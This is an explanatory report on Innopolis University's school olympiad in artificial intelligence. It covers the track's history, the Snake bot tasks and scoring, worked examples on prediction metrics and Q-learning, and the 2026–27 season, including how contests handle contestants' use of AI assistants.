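# The Innopolis Open Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence and Its March 2026 Final

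## What Innopolis Open is and who runs it

Innopolis Open is a group of yearly contests for school students, in subjects from mathematics to robotics. Innopolis University organises them in Tatarstan, a republic of Russia. Each subject is a track (in Russian, *profil*) with its own rounds and awards, and artificial intelligence has been a track since 2020. More than 900 students entered the AI track in the 2025–26 school year and 60 reached its final, according to *ИТ-холдинг Т1 и Университет Иннополис проведут олимпиаду по ИИ для школьников*, an announcement for the following season that the Samara news site Время published in September 2026.

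### Olympiads in Russian schooling

In Russia, an olympiad is a contest in one subject for school students, with qualifying rounds and a final. Older students enter partly because a good result can replace entrance exams. The best known is the state's All-Russian Olympiad. Tambov State University's admission notice for 2026, *Информация о предоставляемых поступающим особых правах и преимуществах при приеме на обучение*, cites the federal education law, under which students who win an award in the All-Russian final may enter university without entrance exams, as may members of Russia's national teams at international olympiads. Universities run many other olympiads, including Innopolis Open. An official yearly list assigns each track of these olympiads one of three levels, and the level affects how much a diploma helps an applicant.

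Most of these contests work similarly. For example, Saint Petersburg Electrotechnical University and the state academy RANEPA organise a mathematics olympiad for grades 5 to 11. Under the rules in their notice *2026 — 2027*, entry is free and any school student may sit the qualifying round. Students who do well in that round advance to the final, and those who earned a diploma the year before go straight to the final.

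Innopolis Open has used two versions of this scheme. For mathematics and informatics in 2024–25, Innopolis University held two independent online qualifying rounds. Students could sit one or both, and only their better result counted towards a place in the final. Each mathematics round lasted four hours and had six problems. Four needed only a numerical answer, and two needed a full written solution. Before each round, the organisers opened a trial session, which did not affect selection, so that students could check that the platform worked for them.

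The other tracks hold their rounds in sequence. Information security started with individual tasks. Students with enough points then formed teams of five, looked for weaknesses in a computer set up for the purpose and wrote a report on what they found. The best teams travelled to the campus for the final. Robotics and AI shared a first round in informatics and programming, after which a student could continue in both tracks. This arrangement is harsher than the one in mathematics, because students who score too few points in the AI track's first round cannot enter the second that season.

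The jury gives two grades of award at the final. A winner (*pobeditel*) holds a first-degree diploma, and a prize-winner (*prizyor*) holds a second- or third-degree one. Several students can be winners in the same final. The 2018 informatics final had 20 winners and 43 prize-winners, 13 with second-degree awards and 30 with third-degree ones (Innopolis University, 2018). The organisers gave the separate title of "absolute winner" to the student with the top score, a ninth-former from Kazan with 478 points. Finalists who win nothing may still receive a certificate of participation, as they did in mathematics in 2025, but it does not carry a diploma's privileges.

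### The university and the town

Innopolis University teaches information technology and robotics in Russian and English. It was founded on 10 December 2012, two weeks before the town around it was officially established, and opened its first bachelor's programme in 2014. It is legally an autonomous non-profit organisation and has been under the federal ministry of digital development since April 2019.

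Innopolis University is small, with about 1,860 students and 152 academic staff in 2026. According to CNews' *Университет «Иннополис» выпустил 357 ИТ-специалистов, исследователей, робототехников и инженеров* (2026), 357 people from 16 countries graduated that summer: 256 with bachelor's degrees, 83 with master's degrees and 18 from the doctoral programme. The AI track has 60 finalists, nearly a quarter the size of that bachelor's class, so even one track's final gives the admissions staff a sizeable group of candidates.

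The university is open about using the contest to recruit students. Its English page for the 2022–23 season, *International Olympiad Innopolis Open*, listed a "fast track to become Innopolis student" as the first reason to take part. Diana Vigerina, who then headed the organising committee for informatics and AI and now runs a department at the university concerned with educational prospects, told Время in 2026 that the AI olympiad is a good way to see the potential of future students. Recruitment helps to explain why the university runs so many rounds without charging for entry, and why the awards come with extra benefits for those who enrol at Innopolis.

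The university's own staff and students did much of the early work on the AI track. Its first scientific and technical committee had four members: an assistant professor, two students and the head of a software development section. In 2024–25, experts from the Russian internet company VK helped develop the olympiad's tasks, and the five best contestants in each track could consult them individually. T1, a Russian IT holding company, is the organising partner for the AI track's 2026–27 season. Dmitry Moroz, who manages T1's work with educational institutions, described the firm's interest as long-term, saying that practical skills gained at school should speed up a later career in IT.

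The town, also called Innopolis, had an estimated 4,451 inhabitants in 2024. Tatarstan's State Council created the settlement by a resolution of 24 December 2012, with a technology park in mind, and it became a town two years later. It is a satellite of nearby Kazan, the capital of the republic and the nearest big city, but it is a separate municipality in a different district, so reports that place the AI final "in Kazan" are imprecise. When the campus hosted the final of a national informatics olympiad in 2017, the organisers arranged tours to Kazan and Sviyazhsk, a robot show and lectures (Innopolis University, 2017).

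### How the tracks appeared

Innopolis Open began with one subject and grew to six over eight years. The organisers' briefing note for the 2022–23 season, *Справка о Международной олимпиаде Innopolis Open*, gives the fullest chronology and describes the work in each track.

| Track | First year | What contestants did in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Informatics | 2014 | Devised algorithms and programmed them, individually, under the rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics |
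| Mathematics | 2015 | Solved at least six problems a round, individually, under the rules of the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Information security | 2018 | Worked on cryptography, network traffic, web vulnerabilities and simulated attacks, alone and in teams |
| Robotics | 2019 | Solved problems in programming, geometry and analysis, then worked with real robots at the final |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 | Chose and applied machine-learning methods, with mathematics and programming, alone and in teams |
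| Fintech | 2022 | Built software for finance, including contracts for a blockchain platform at the final |

The first two tracks are classical olympiads, modelled on international contests that already had established rules. The later tracks are closer to what the university teaches and what its partner companies do. Robotics, for example, was meant as a harder alternative to the All-Russian Robotics Olympiad for older children. The AI track is also in this second group. The organisers described its key skill as choosing the right algorithm for a problem, and they had no long-standing international syllabus to copy.

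The starting date is less clear than the table suggests. Innopolis University's *Innopolis Open Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, the AI track's first web page, dated the whole olympiad from 2015 and listed its fields as computer science, mathematics, information security and robotics. FIB UPC's *Innopolis Open Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a notice from the informatics faculty of the Polytechnic University of Catalonia in Barcelona, gives the same year, but it closely follows the organisers' wording and is hardly independent evidence.

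Taken literally, the 2015 version cannot be right for every field it covers, since information security and robotics were added in 2018 and 2019. The one-year gap is most likely due to the school calendar. An Innopolis season starts with qualifying rounds in the autumn and ends with a final in February or March, so a first season that opened late in 2014 would have produced its first finalists in 2015. The briefing note, written for the autumn of 2022, is consistent with this because it counts eight years of participants, and there were eight complete seasons from 2014–15 to 2021–22. The more detailed chronology, which gives 2014 for informatics, is the better one to use.

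Fintech was soon dropped from the list, and by 2024–25 Innopolis University was offering five tracks: informatics, mathematics, information security (which its English pages call cyber security), robotics and artificial intelligence. The AI track is running again in 2026–27. Registration closed on 1 November 2026, the first qualifying round was on 7–8 November, and the final is due on the campus in March 2027.

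The olympiad's name has also changed. In 2018 the university still called it the Open Olympiad of Innopolis University, and early results appear under that title.

### Who may enter, and how many do

Entry is free. For 2024–25, the university invited students from Russia and other countries in grades 7 to 11, or up to grade 12 where schooling lasts that long. In Russia, students in these grades are roughly 13 to 18 years old. Students register by choosing a track on the website and filling in a form, and don't need a nomination from their school.

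The AI track has had slightly different entry limits from the other tracks. For its first season, the university opened it to grades 9 to 11 and to first- and second-year college students. The Barcelona faculty passed on an invitation for students to join directly at the second round. In 2026–27 the track admits younger pupils, from grade 7, as well as first- and second-year students at Russia's secondary vocational colleges, which many teenagers attend after grade 9 instead of the last two years of school.

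In 2020, the organisers put participation in Innopolis Open as a whole at more than 10,000 school students a year, from 30 countries. In 2022, they counted more than 61,000 students from 80 regions of Russia over eight years in *Справка о Международной олимпиаде Innopolis Open*.

These totals do not quite match. The second works out at about 7,600 a year, well short of 10,000. Growth could explain some of the difference, because the olympiad had only one track in its first year. The larger count may also leave out foreigners, as it refers to students from Russian regions, and people who enter more than one track could be counted once or several times. Both totals show that thousands of students try the early rounds each year, but they are too rough to establish a trend, and neither is recent.

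The AI track is a small part of Innopolis Open. It had about 900 entrants in 2025–26, which would be less than a tenth of the total if the yearly figure from 2020 still held. About one in fifteen reached the final. The organisers expected around a thousand entrants for 2026–27.

Foreign contestants compete in the olympiad, though the totals show little about how they are split between tracks. The 2018 informatics contestants came from 30 Russian regions and at least 16 other countries, including China, Estonia, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands, Serbia and most of the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. Informatics is also the easiest track to enter from abroad. For its 2025 final, the university planned several venues in Russia and other countries and let foreign contestants take part online, whereas the information security final required a trip to Innopolis.

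### Two contests with the initials IOAI

The AI track's name complicates searches for its early history. In 2020 the university shortened "Innopolis Open in artificial intelligence" to IOAI and used the initials in the track's web and email addresses. FIB UPC also used them in its notice of 14 December 2020.

Today IOAI nearly always means the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate contest between national teams. Bulgaria initiated it, and 40 teams registered for the first edition in 2024, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA's *Bulgaria Wins One Gold, Two Bronze Medals in 1st International AI Olympiad*. The third edition took place in Kazakhstan in August 2026, according to AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026), a notice from one of the organisations that prepare the Russian team. The Innopolis track used the initials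 first, by almost four years, and the two contests have no common origin.

The Russian names are even easier to confuse. The 2026 announcement of the Innopolis track calls it the *Mezhdunarodnaya olimpiada Innopolisa po iskusstvennomu intellektu*, the "International Olympiad of Innopolis in Artificial Intelligence". Without the word *Innopolisa*, this would be the name of the other contest. An "international AI olympiad" on a CV could mean a medal from the national-team event or a diploma from Innopolis, which are quite different achievements.

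The date usually shows which olympiad "IOAI" refers to. There was no national-team contest before 2024, so a result or course from 2020 or 2021 labelled "IOAI" belongs to Innopolis. For later years, how students enter is a better guide, since they sign themselves up for Innopolis Open but compete in the national-team contest as members of a country's team.

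## Earlier seasons, from Snake bots to mathematics rounds

The AI track's first season, in 2020–21, ended with students writing programs that played Snake. By 2024–25, the two qualifying rounds tested conventional programming and mathematics.

### The 2020–21 season

The university's schedule for the first season omits the year, but the track started in 2020, and FIB UPC's December 2020 notice dates the first round to 22 November 2020.

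School students had to register by 20 November and sat the first qualifying round online two days later. College students had until 20 December and went straight into the second round, which was also online and ran from 1 December to 17 January. Everyone who registered could take a free AI course by the university's professors. It prepared students directly for the final by teaching them to write a game bot (a program that plays a game by itself) and to solve problems by search. The final was also held online, on 31 January and 6–7 February 2021, about three weeks later than the organisers first planned.

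The organisers advertised the track as Russia's first olympiad for school and college students in the "AI Cup format". The name probably refers to the Russian AI Cup, a contest in which programmers write bots for a game. According to FIB UPC, students first solved olympiad programming problems with machine learning, then had limited time to write a strategy for a character in a player-against-player game.

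The game was Snake for two players. According to Innopolis University's *IOAI20. Финал. Проектный тур*, the task sheet for the final's two-day project round, each contestant wrote a Python program to steer one snake on a 14-by-14 board. A game lasted at most 180 turns. Each turn, the program received the positions of both snakes and the apple, and had one second to return up, down, left or right. Each apple was worth one point. A snake died if it left the board or ran into a snake's body, or if its program crashed or responded late.

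Contestants could use the internet and any libraries they had prepared, but could not get help from a coach or anyone else. At the end of the first day, the jury held a trial tournament in which every program played every other. Contestants then saw the detailed results and had the second day to improve their code.

Innopolis University listed ten scores on its Snake leaderboard: 25, 23, 21, 15, 15, 12, 10, 6, 3 and 3. It did not explain the scale, but the scores fit a single round-robin with three points for a win and one for a draw. Ten programs would play 45 games, and the scores total 133, which is what 43 wins and two draws would give. If this is right, the top three programs won every game against the other seven except for one draw.

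The jury calculated the marks for the project round quite differently. It ran ten games in which the same contestant's program steered both snakes, and awarded up to 51 points:

| What the program had to do | Points |
|---|---|
| Keep moving after the third tick | 1 |
| Never hit its own body while it had a free cell to move to | 10 |
| Never leave the board while it had a free cell to move to | 10 |
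| Never hit the other snake while it had a free cell to move to | 10 |
| Eat at least one apple in every game | 15 |
| Force the other snake to crash in at least three games | 5 |

A carefully written program with no strategy for beating an opponent could earn 46 of the 51 points. The last five required beating a copy of the same program, so a program too good to be trapped could never earn them. The scoring scheme mostly tested whether students could write correct code to a specification, and it gave them little reason to use machine learning.

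### The university's own Snake competition

According to *Snakes AI Competition 2020 and 2021 Report* (Brown, Pires de Araújo and Grichshenko, 2021), the game began in an introductory programming course at Innopolis in 2019, where students built it and entered bots in a contest at the end of the semester. The university then opened a competition to outsiders as part of the IEEE Conference on Games in 2020 and 2021. Pires de Araújo and Grichshenko also sat on the AI track's scientific and technical committee, which probably explains why the olympiad chose Snake. The competition's website, AI Snakes, recommends the game for first courses in programming and algorithms, a level that a good school student can reach.

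The rules were close to the olympiad's. Both snakes moved at the same time, always forward, and grew by one cell when they ate. The board held one apple at a time, and the next one appeared on a random free cell. Crashes and late answers lost the game, as in the olympiad. When two heads collided, the longer snake won, and equal lengths gave a draw. If both snakes were alive after three minutes, the one that had eaten more apples won.

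AI Snakes asked competitors for a single Java file, while the olympiad required Python. In both versions, the contestant writes a method called `chooseDirection`, which receives the player's snake, the opponent, the size of the board and the apple. The Python version looks like a port of the Java one, although it is unknown whether the organisers translated the code or wrote it afresh. After the 2021 AI Snakes competition, entrants suggested allowing Python, which the olympiad had already done.

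Bots in the university competition played a round-robin, and the organisers ranked them by wins and then by draws. Brown and colleagues give three games per pair in 2020 and 30 in 2021, an increase that made the results depend less on where the apples happened to appear. The 2020 number can't be right, because each of the seven bots would have played only 18 games, and the results table lists 24 wins for the winner.

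### Why the nearest apple can be a trap

A program that considers only the next tick will usually take the apple if it can. In the position below, on a four-by-four board, this is a mistake. Black's snake is four cells long and White's is three. When a snake moves, its tail cell becomes free unless the snake eats and grows on that tick.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | White | White (tail) | | |
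| **3** | White (head) | | | |
| **2** | | | | Black (tail) |
| **1** | Apple | Black (head) | Black | Black |

Black's head is on b1. Moving right would hit Black's own neck and moving down would leave the board, so Black can legally move only left to a1, taking the apple, or up to b2. White's head is on a3, and White can move down to a2 or right to b3. The snakes move simultaneously, so the first tick can end in four ways.

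| Black's first move | White's first move | What can happen on the second tick |
|---|---|---|
| a1, eating the apple | a2 | Black dies, because White's body fills a2 and Black's own body fills b1 |
| a1, eating the apple | b3 | Black leaves the corner through a2, one apple ahead |
| b2 | a2 | White's only safe cell is a1, where it eats the apple. Black moves on safely, one apple behind |
| b2 | b3 | Both snakes have a safe move, and the apple stays on a1 |

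Programmers call this branching set of possibilities a game tree. The standard way to choose a move is minimax. The program finds the opponent's most damaging reply to each of its own possible moves, then picks the move whose worst result is least bad. Here the worst result of taking the apple is death, and the worst result of going to b2 is falling one apple behind, so Black should go to b2. Minimax is a little too pessimistic for Snake, because White has to choose without seeing Black's move, but a program that relies on White making a mistake loses the game if White doesn't make one.

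Looking one tick further makes b2 even better. Suppose White goes to a2 and then eats the apple on a1. White's body is now on a2 and Black's is still on b1, so White is trapped in the corner and dies on the third tick. A search has to look three ticks ahead to count this line as a win for Black, because after two ticks Black has only lost an apple.

The university's sample solution to the olympiad task would fall into this trap. The program first works out which free cells connect to each other using flood fill, which spreads from each cell to its neighbours. If the free cells form more than one region, it rejects moves into a region with fewer cells than its snake. It then takes the remaining move that is closest to the apple, after checking that the opponent is not about to enter the same cell. In this position all the free cells form one region, so the program would go to a1. A copy playing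 White would go to a2 because that is also closer to the apple, and would happen to block the exit. Under the olympiad's marking scheme the contestant would lose no points for this, since the trapped snake had no free cell, and it could even help to earn the five points for forcing a crash.

### Which methods did well

The number of possible move sequences grows quickly as a bot searches further ahead. A snake has up to three moves that don't turn it back into its own neck, so two snakes have up to nine combinations per tick. That makes up to 81 sequences after two ticks and about 3.5 billion after ten. The leading bots in the university competition used several methods to get a useful answer within one second.

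The top two in 2020 used versions of iterative deepening. The program searches one tick ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out, so it always has a move ready from the last search it completed. The method also needs little memory. The leading bots of 2021 combined it with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that can't affect the decision. In the position above, a program that had already examined b2 could reject the apple move as soon as it found White's reply on a2. It would not need to look at b3, because one fatal reply already makes the apple the worse choice.

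The methods used by the top three in 2021 also included Monte Carlo tree search and A\*. Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a move is by playing out many partly random games from it, and spends more time on moves that are doing well. A\* finds a shortest route around obstacles, for example to the apple, but does not by itself account for what the opponent might do.

A search that stops before the end of the game also needs a way to score the positions it reaches. Serpentine, a team from Eindhoven University of Technology that won in 2021 with 192 victories, wrote a formula for this by hand. It combined the length of the snake, its distance from the apple and the number of empty cells that Serpentine's snake could reach before its opponent. The bot that had won in 2020 came second with 152 victories. Eita Aoki of the Japanese company Heroz had written that bot and also entered a newer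 one, which came third.

Strategy mattered as well as search. The best bots of 2020 put survival ahead of eating, a sensible choice because the risk of a collision rises as the snakes grow, while there is still only one apple to win. Once it was ahead, Serpentine's 2020 bot circled the apple to keep the opponent away until time ran out. For 2021 the organisers added a rule that moved any apple left uneaten for ten seconds.

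None of these methods has to learn from data. Brown and colleagues concluded that entrants had relied mainly on graph algorithms and hand-made rules, and they hoped to see neural networks and genetic programming in future. *Rolling Horizon Co-evolution for Snake AI Competition*, a chapter published later, in 2024, compares an evolutionary algorithm with graph searches in the Innopolis game. In *Winter Challenge 2026*, a forum discussion of a snake contest on the programming site CodinGame, one entrant described using a small neural network to score positions inside a search, which Serpentine had done with a formula. ARC Prize has had language models play Snake against each other, with the board given as text.

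For finalists in 2021, a short search program was a more sensible way to control the snake than reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions. Reinforcement learning was possible in principle, but finalists had two days to work and most of the marks were for not crashing.

### The 2022–23 season

Two years later the selection was longer and included teamwork. The first qualifying stage consisted of two contests, on 23 October and 20 November 2022, and the second stage took place on 28–29 January 2023. The organisers told contestants in Innopolis Open's message feed, *#InnopolisOpen2021 in mathematics*, that they would take the first two contests individually and work in teams in January. The final was on 17–19 March 2023.

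The organisers' briefing note, *Справка о Международной олимпиаде Innopolis Open*, listed the track's subjects as big data, machine learning and deep learning, along with mathematics and programming. It gave the same two dates in October and November for the AI, robotics and fintech tracks. The three tracks probably shared the contests on those dates, in which case the contests can't have contained much that was specific to AI.

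The final still had a good deal of conventional programming. One part was a set of five problems. The fourth gives a tree, a network of points where exactly one path joins any two. Each point is blue or red, and a move selects one link and switches the colour of the points at both ends. For a tree of *n* points, the contestant's program has to turn every point red in at most *n* − 1 moves or report that this is impossible.

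Each move switches the colours of two points, so an odd number of blue points stays odd and can never reach zero. In that case the answer is "impossible". If the number is even, the program starts from a point with only one link. It uses the link if the point is blue, because no other move can change that point's colour, and skips it if the point is red. It then removes the point and repeats the step on the smaller tree. The program processes each link only once, which is fast enough for the largest tests, with 200,000 points.

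The problem was worth 100 points, with partial credit for slower programs. Of the nineteen contestants, four earned full marks and eight got 10 points for spotting the odd case.

This is a good algorithms problem, but it involves no data or training. A student from the informatics track would have found it familiar. The January team round also had at least one such problem, "Maximum Coverage". Machine learning may have had a larger part in the rest of the three-day final, which had room for team tasks.

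### The 2024–25 season

The first round of the 2024–25 season, shared with robotics, ran from 23 November to 8 December 2024. Innopolis University advised students to study recursion, combinatorics and other techniques from competitive programming.

The second round separated the two tracks. Robotics students had four weeks to solve problems on sensors, navigation and robot movement, with webinars to help them learn the material. AI students had a team round in applied mathematics on 17–19 January 2025. It covered probability and basic statistics, combinatorics, graphs and introductory calculus, which students would need before they could study AI properly.

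The following problem, invented for this report, illustrates the probability involved. A factory camera checks parts for cracks, and 4% of the parts are cracked. The camera flags 90% of the cracked parts, but also 5% of the sound ones. If it flags a part, how likely is the part to be cracked?

In a batch of 1,000 parts, 40 would be cracked, and the camera would flag 36 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 sound ones, making 84 flagged parts in total. The probability that a flagged part is cracked is therefore 36/84 = 3/7, or about 43%. Even though the camera catches nine cracks out of ten, a flagged part is more likely to be sound than cracked because sound parts are so much more common.

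Suppose the camera takes a second picture of each part, and its errors in the two pictures are independent. It flags a cracked part twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a sound one with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Out of 1,000 parts, it flags on average 32.4 cracked parts and 2.4 sound ones twice, so the probability that a part flagged twice is cracked is 32.4/34.8, or about 93%.

Some simple machine-learning programs, such as naive Bayes spam filters, combine evidence in this way, treating each word of a message as a separate clue. But a spam filter has to estimate the probabilities from examples, while in the problem they are given. A team could do very well in a round of such problems without having trained a model.

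The final took place on 14–17 March 2025. It opened with an individual round of informatics problems similar to those of the first online round. The organisers then put the finalists into teams and gave them the tasks for the main part. The university did not describe these tasks in its programme, but they were the only part of the season in which machine learning could have played a large role.

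## The 2026–27 season and how its tasks work

Machine learning has a larger place in the plans for 2026–27 than it had in the qualifying rounds two years earlier. Время reported in September 2026 that contestants write code in Python, train models and analyse the results, and that finalists will also face tasks in reinforcement learning. The organisers did not say how they would divide this work between the rounds, so the first round could still have consisted mostly of conventional programming.

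### Dates and entrants

The season has three stages and is for students in grades 7 to 11 and first- and second-year college students. The first stage, open to everyone who had registered, ran remotely on 7–8 November 2026. Those with enough points go on to a second remote round in January 2027, and the final is on the Innopolis campus in March.

If the organisers get the thousand or so entrants they expected and invite 60 finalists again, about one entrant in seventeen will reach the on-campus final. The first-round results do not seem to be public as of early December, so it is unclear how many students took part or what score they needed to advance.

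The first round lasts a weekend, compared with 16 days in 2024. Students therefore have less time to learn a method after seeing the problems, or to find someone else to solve them.

### T1 and the summer school

The university and T1, its partner for the season, also ran their first summer school together on 3–16 August 2026. It was free, and 100 students came to the campus. The university's rector, Alexander Gasnikov, said that T1 had experience organising national AI olympiads, according to Newslab's *Университет Иннополис и ИТ-холдинг Т1 запускают бесплатную летнюю школу по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). It isn't clear whether T1's staff help write tasks for the Innopolis contest, as VK's experts did in 2024–25.

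The company has a commercial reason to be interested. Russian recruitment sites carried almost 200,000 AI-related vacancies in 2025, 18% more than the year before, according to J'son & Partners Consulting figures that the organisers cited. The count is rough because one job can appear on several sites, but an employer that expects to compete for people with AI skills will want to meet them early.

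CNews reported that the school was for grades 7 to 11 and that students had until 9 July to register. Students took a test at the start, and the teachers used the results to put them into three groups.

| Group | Main topics | Final project |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Introduction to data science, text processing, computer vision and machine learning | Sort news stories by topic, tone and time of publication |
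| Basic | Classical machine learning, recommender systems, collecting data from the web, reinforcement learning | Collect and clean news stories, classify them and look for anomalies |
| Advanced | Algorithms, matrix factorisation, computer vision without ready-made libraries, deep reinforcement learning | Build a "happiness index" from social media posts |

The programme also included a team hackathon, with a task that combined text, images and reinforcement learning, and a closing individual olympiad. Some of the teachers were on the jury for the regional stage of the All-Russian school olympiad in AI. T1's experts lectured on neural networks in medicine and gave a class on Sfera, a platform for software development.

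The organisers designed the school as preparation for AI olympiads in general, so its programme is not a syllabus for the Innopolis final. It is still a useful guide to what experienced jury members think contestants should know. The school also gave some students a head start. If all 100 entered the Innopolis contest, they would make up about a tenth of the expected field.

### From training data to a ranking

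AI contests for school students often include a prediction task. Tasks in the remote round of the 2026 All-Russian AI olympiad included writing code, building a model that makes accurate predictions and answering ten questions about a table of data, according to Учительская газета's *Школьники и студенты могут присоединиться к олимпиаде по ИИ до 6 октября* (2026). In a regional contest in May 2026, contestants submitted models for scoring on objective metrics, as the organisers explain in NEOAI's *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*.

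The following example is invented and is not an Innopolis task. A bicycle-hire company wants to know which of its bicycles will break down next week. The jury gives contestants a training file with 4,000 rows, each describing one bicycle in some past week. The columns give the bicycle's age, the distance since its last service, and the number of recent rides and rider complaints. A final column, the label, is 1 if the bicycle broke down the following week and 0 if it didn't.

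Contestants also get a test file with 1,000 other bicycles. It has the same columns except for the label, which only the jury has.

A sensible contestant starts by looking for problems in the data, such as missing distances or a few bicycles that appear to be 200 years old. A more dangerous problem, which programmers call leakage, is a column that gives away the answer. If the training file included the cost of next week's repairs, a model could use it to predict breakdowns perfectly, but the company would never have that figure in time to make a real prediction.

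The contestant then sets aside perhaps 1,000 of the 4,000 training rows and trains a model on the other 3,000. Training means adjusting the model until its predictions fit the known labels well. A decision tree, for instance, might learn to predict "yes" for bicycles that have gone more than 600 kilometres since a service and have at least two complaints. The code can be very short because standard Python libraries do most of the calculation, but the contestant has to choose the model, the columns and the settings.

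The jury withholds the labels for the 1,000 test rows so that it can check whether a model has learned anything general. A program that memorised all 3,000 training rows would get every one of them right but could still be useless on a new bicycle. Fitting the training data too closely in this way is called overfitting.

Finally, the contestant runs the model on the test file and submits 1,000 answers. The jury's program compares them with the hidden labels, calculates a score and ranks the contestants. Many contests show a provisional ranking, or leaderboard, based on part of the test data. They use the rest after submissions close, because a contestant who sees a score after every attempt can gradually fit the answers to that first part.

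### Choosing a metric

The metric is the rule for calculating the score, and a poor one can give a worthless model a high score. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test bicycles broke down. A program that always answers "no" is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95% even though it hasn't found any of the breakdowns.

The F1 score is a common alternative when one answer is rare. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of real positive cases that the model finds. If a model finds TP positive cases, raises FP false alarms and misses FN positive cases, then

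F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For the program that always answers "no", TP and FP are both 0 and FN is 50, so F1 is 0.

The table compares this program with two real models. The costs are based on the company spending an assumed 300 roubles to check and fix each bicycle the model flags, and 3,000 roubles on each breakdown the model misses.

| Model | Breakdowns found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Cost in roubles |
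|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 150,000 |
| Cautious | 30 of 50 | 30 | 95% | 0.55 | 78,000 |
| Eager | 40 of 50 | 60 | 93% | 0.53 | 60,000 |

The cautious model is no more accurate than the program that does nothing, and the eager model is less accurate. Both models have higher F1 scores than that program, with the cautious model slightly ahead, but the eager model would save the company the most money.

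The cautious and eager models could be the same model with different thresholds. Most classifiers produce a probability, and the contestant decides how high it must be before the answer becomes "yes". A contestant trying to win should set the threshold to suit the jury's metric, while one advising the company should set it to suit the costs. Choosing a threshold is a small example of the work Diana Vigerina of Innopolis University described to Время, in which contestants have no ready-made algorithm and must choose an approach and evaluate the result themselves.

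### When a lead may be luck

Even with a good metric, small differences on a leaderboard can be meaningless. Take another task, in which a model gets 80% of 400 test items right. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one random test set to another, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

A rival with 81% has only four more correct answers. Both models answer the same 400 items, so the fairest comparison uses the items that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose there are 36 of these, and the rival's model is right on 20 and the other on 16. If the two models were equally good, each of the 36 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 62% of the time. The one-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that the rival has the better model.

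Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a contestant submitted 20 models, each with a true score of 80% and independent errors, the highest score would average nearly 84%. In practice, one contestant's models tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

A larger test set reduces the standard error, but slowly. The jury would need 6,400 items, 16 times as many, to bring it down to half a point. Using several different tasks is usually more practical and tests a wider range of skills. Reducing the error matters most near the diploma cutoff, where a few lucky answers can decide the result.

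### Reinforcement learning in the final

The prediction task above comes with correct answers to learn from, but in reinforcement learning there are only rewards, and the reward for an early decision may come much later.

The standard description has three parts. The state is the situation the program is in, an action is something it can do there, and the reward is the number it receives afterwards. In Snake, the state would be the positions of the snakes and the apple, the actions would be the directions a snake can move, and eating the apple could give a reward of 1.

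Q-learning is one of the simplest methods, though the organisers have not announced which methods finalists will need. The program keeps a table with a value for each action in each state. The value estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After every move, the program updates one entry:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best next value − old value).

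The best next value is the highest value in the table for the state the program has just reached. The discount, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate controls how much a single experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the old value is 2, the reward is 1, the best next value is 4, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The latest move gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for the action's value, which is 2.6 more than the old value. The program moves halfway towards the new estimate, so the new value is 2 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.3. If the same thing happened again, the value would rise to 3.95, and with further repetitions it would approach 4.6.

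This rule lets a reward at the end of a task influence decisions at the beginning. For example, a robot might need three moves to reach a charger at the end of a corridor. It gets a reward of 10 for arriving and nothing before that. All values start at 0, and the learning rate and discount are the same as before. If the robot goes straight to the charger each time, the values of its three moves change as follows.

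| After run | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, the robot learns only about its last move, and the first move gains no value until the third run. A real robot would not know the way at the start, so it also has to explore. If it never explored, it might keep using the first route that worked. A simple approach is to choose the move with the highest value most of the time and a random move, say, one time in ten.

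A table works for a corridor but not for larger problems. On the 14-by-14 Snake board, the two heads and the apple can be arranged in about 7.4 million ways, before counting the snakes' bodies. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that can estimate values for states that did not appear in training. This method can handle much larger problems, but training is slower and less predictable, which is a serious drawback in a final that lasts a few days.

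Contestants who can choose the rewards themselves can also go wrong in choosing them. Suppose someone tries to help the robot by giving it 1 point for each step towards the charger, nothing for a step away, and 4 points for arriving, which ends the run. From the cell next to the charger, the robot can take the 4 points or step back and forth forever. With the discount, stepping back and forth is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ and so on, or about 4.74 points, which is more than 4, so a robot that learns perfectly will never charge itself.

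### AI assistants in the remote rounds

An AI agent can now do the whole bicycle task. Given the files and instructions, it can check the columns, write the code, train several models, compare them on rows it has set aside and produce the file of answers. The task on Q-learning in a corridor is even easier for it. We therefore can't tell from a good score alone in a remote round whether a student understood the material or used a capable assistant.

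Cheating by a small share of entrants could distort the selection. If 50 of 1,000 entrants had an agent do their work and all finished at the top, the other 950 would compete for the remaining 10 of the 60 places in the final.

The organisers did not mention AI assistants or remote supervision when they announced the season. Other contests have dealt with AI use in several ways. Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, lets contestants use AI to translate a problem or complete minor pieces of code during its rated rounds, but they may not give the problem to an AI system or use one to write the main logic of a solution. The distinction is reasonable, but organisers can't see most of what happens on a contestant's computer.

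A Russian programming olympiad has a stricter rule for its qualifying round, where contestants must work alone and without AI, language models or any other tool that generates solution code, according to open.olympiads.ru's *Qualification contest rules*. In a later part of the olympiad, remote contestants must record their camera, microphone and screen throughout and send the organisers a link to the recording, according to the site's *Information for remote participants*. Recording removes the need for live supervision, but someone still has to watch the files.

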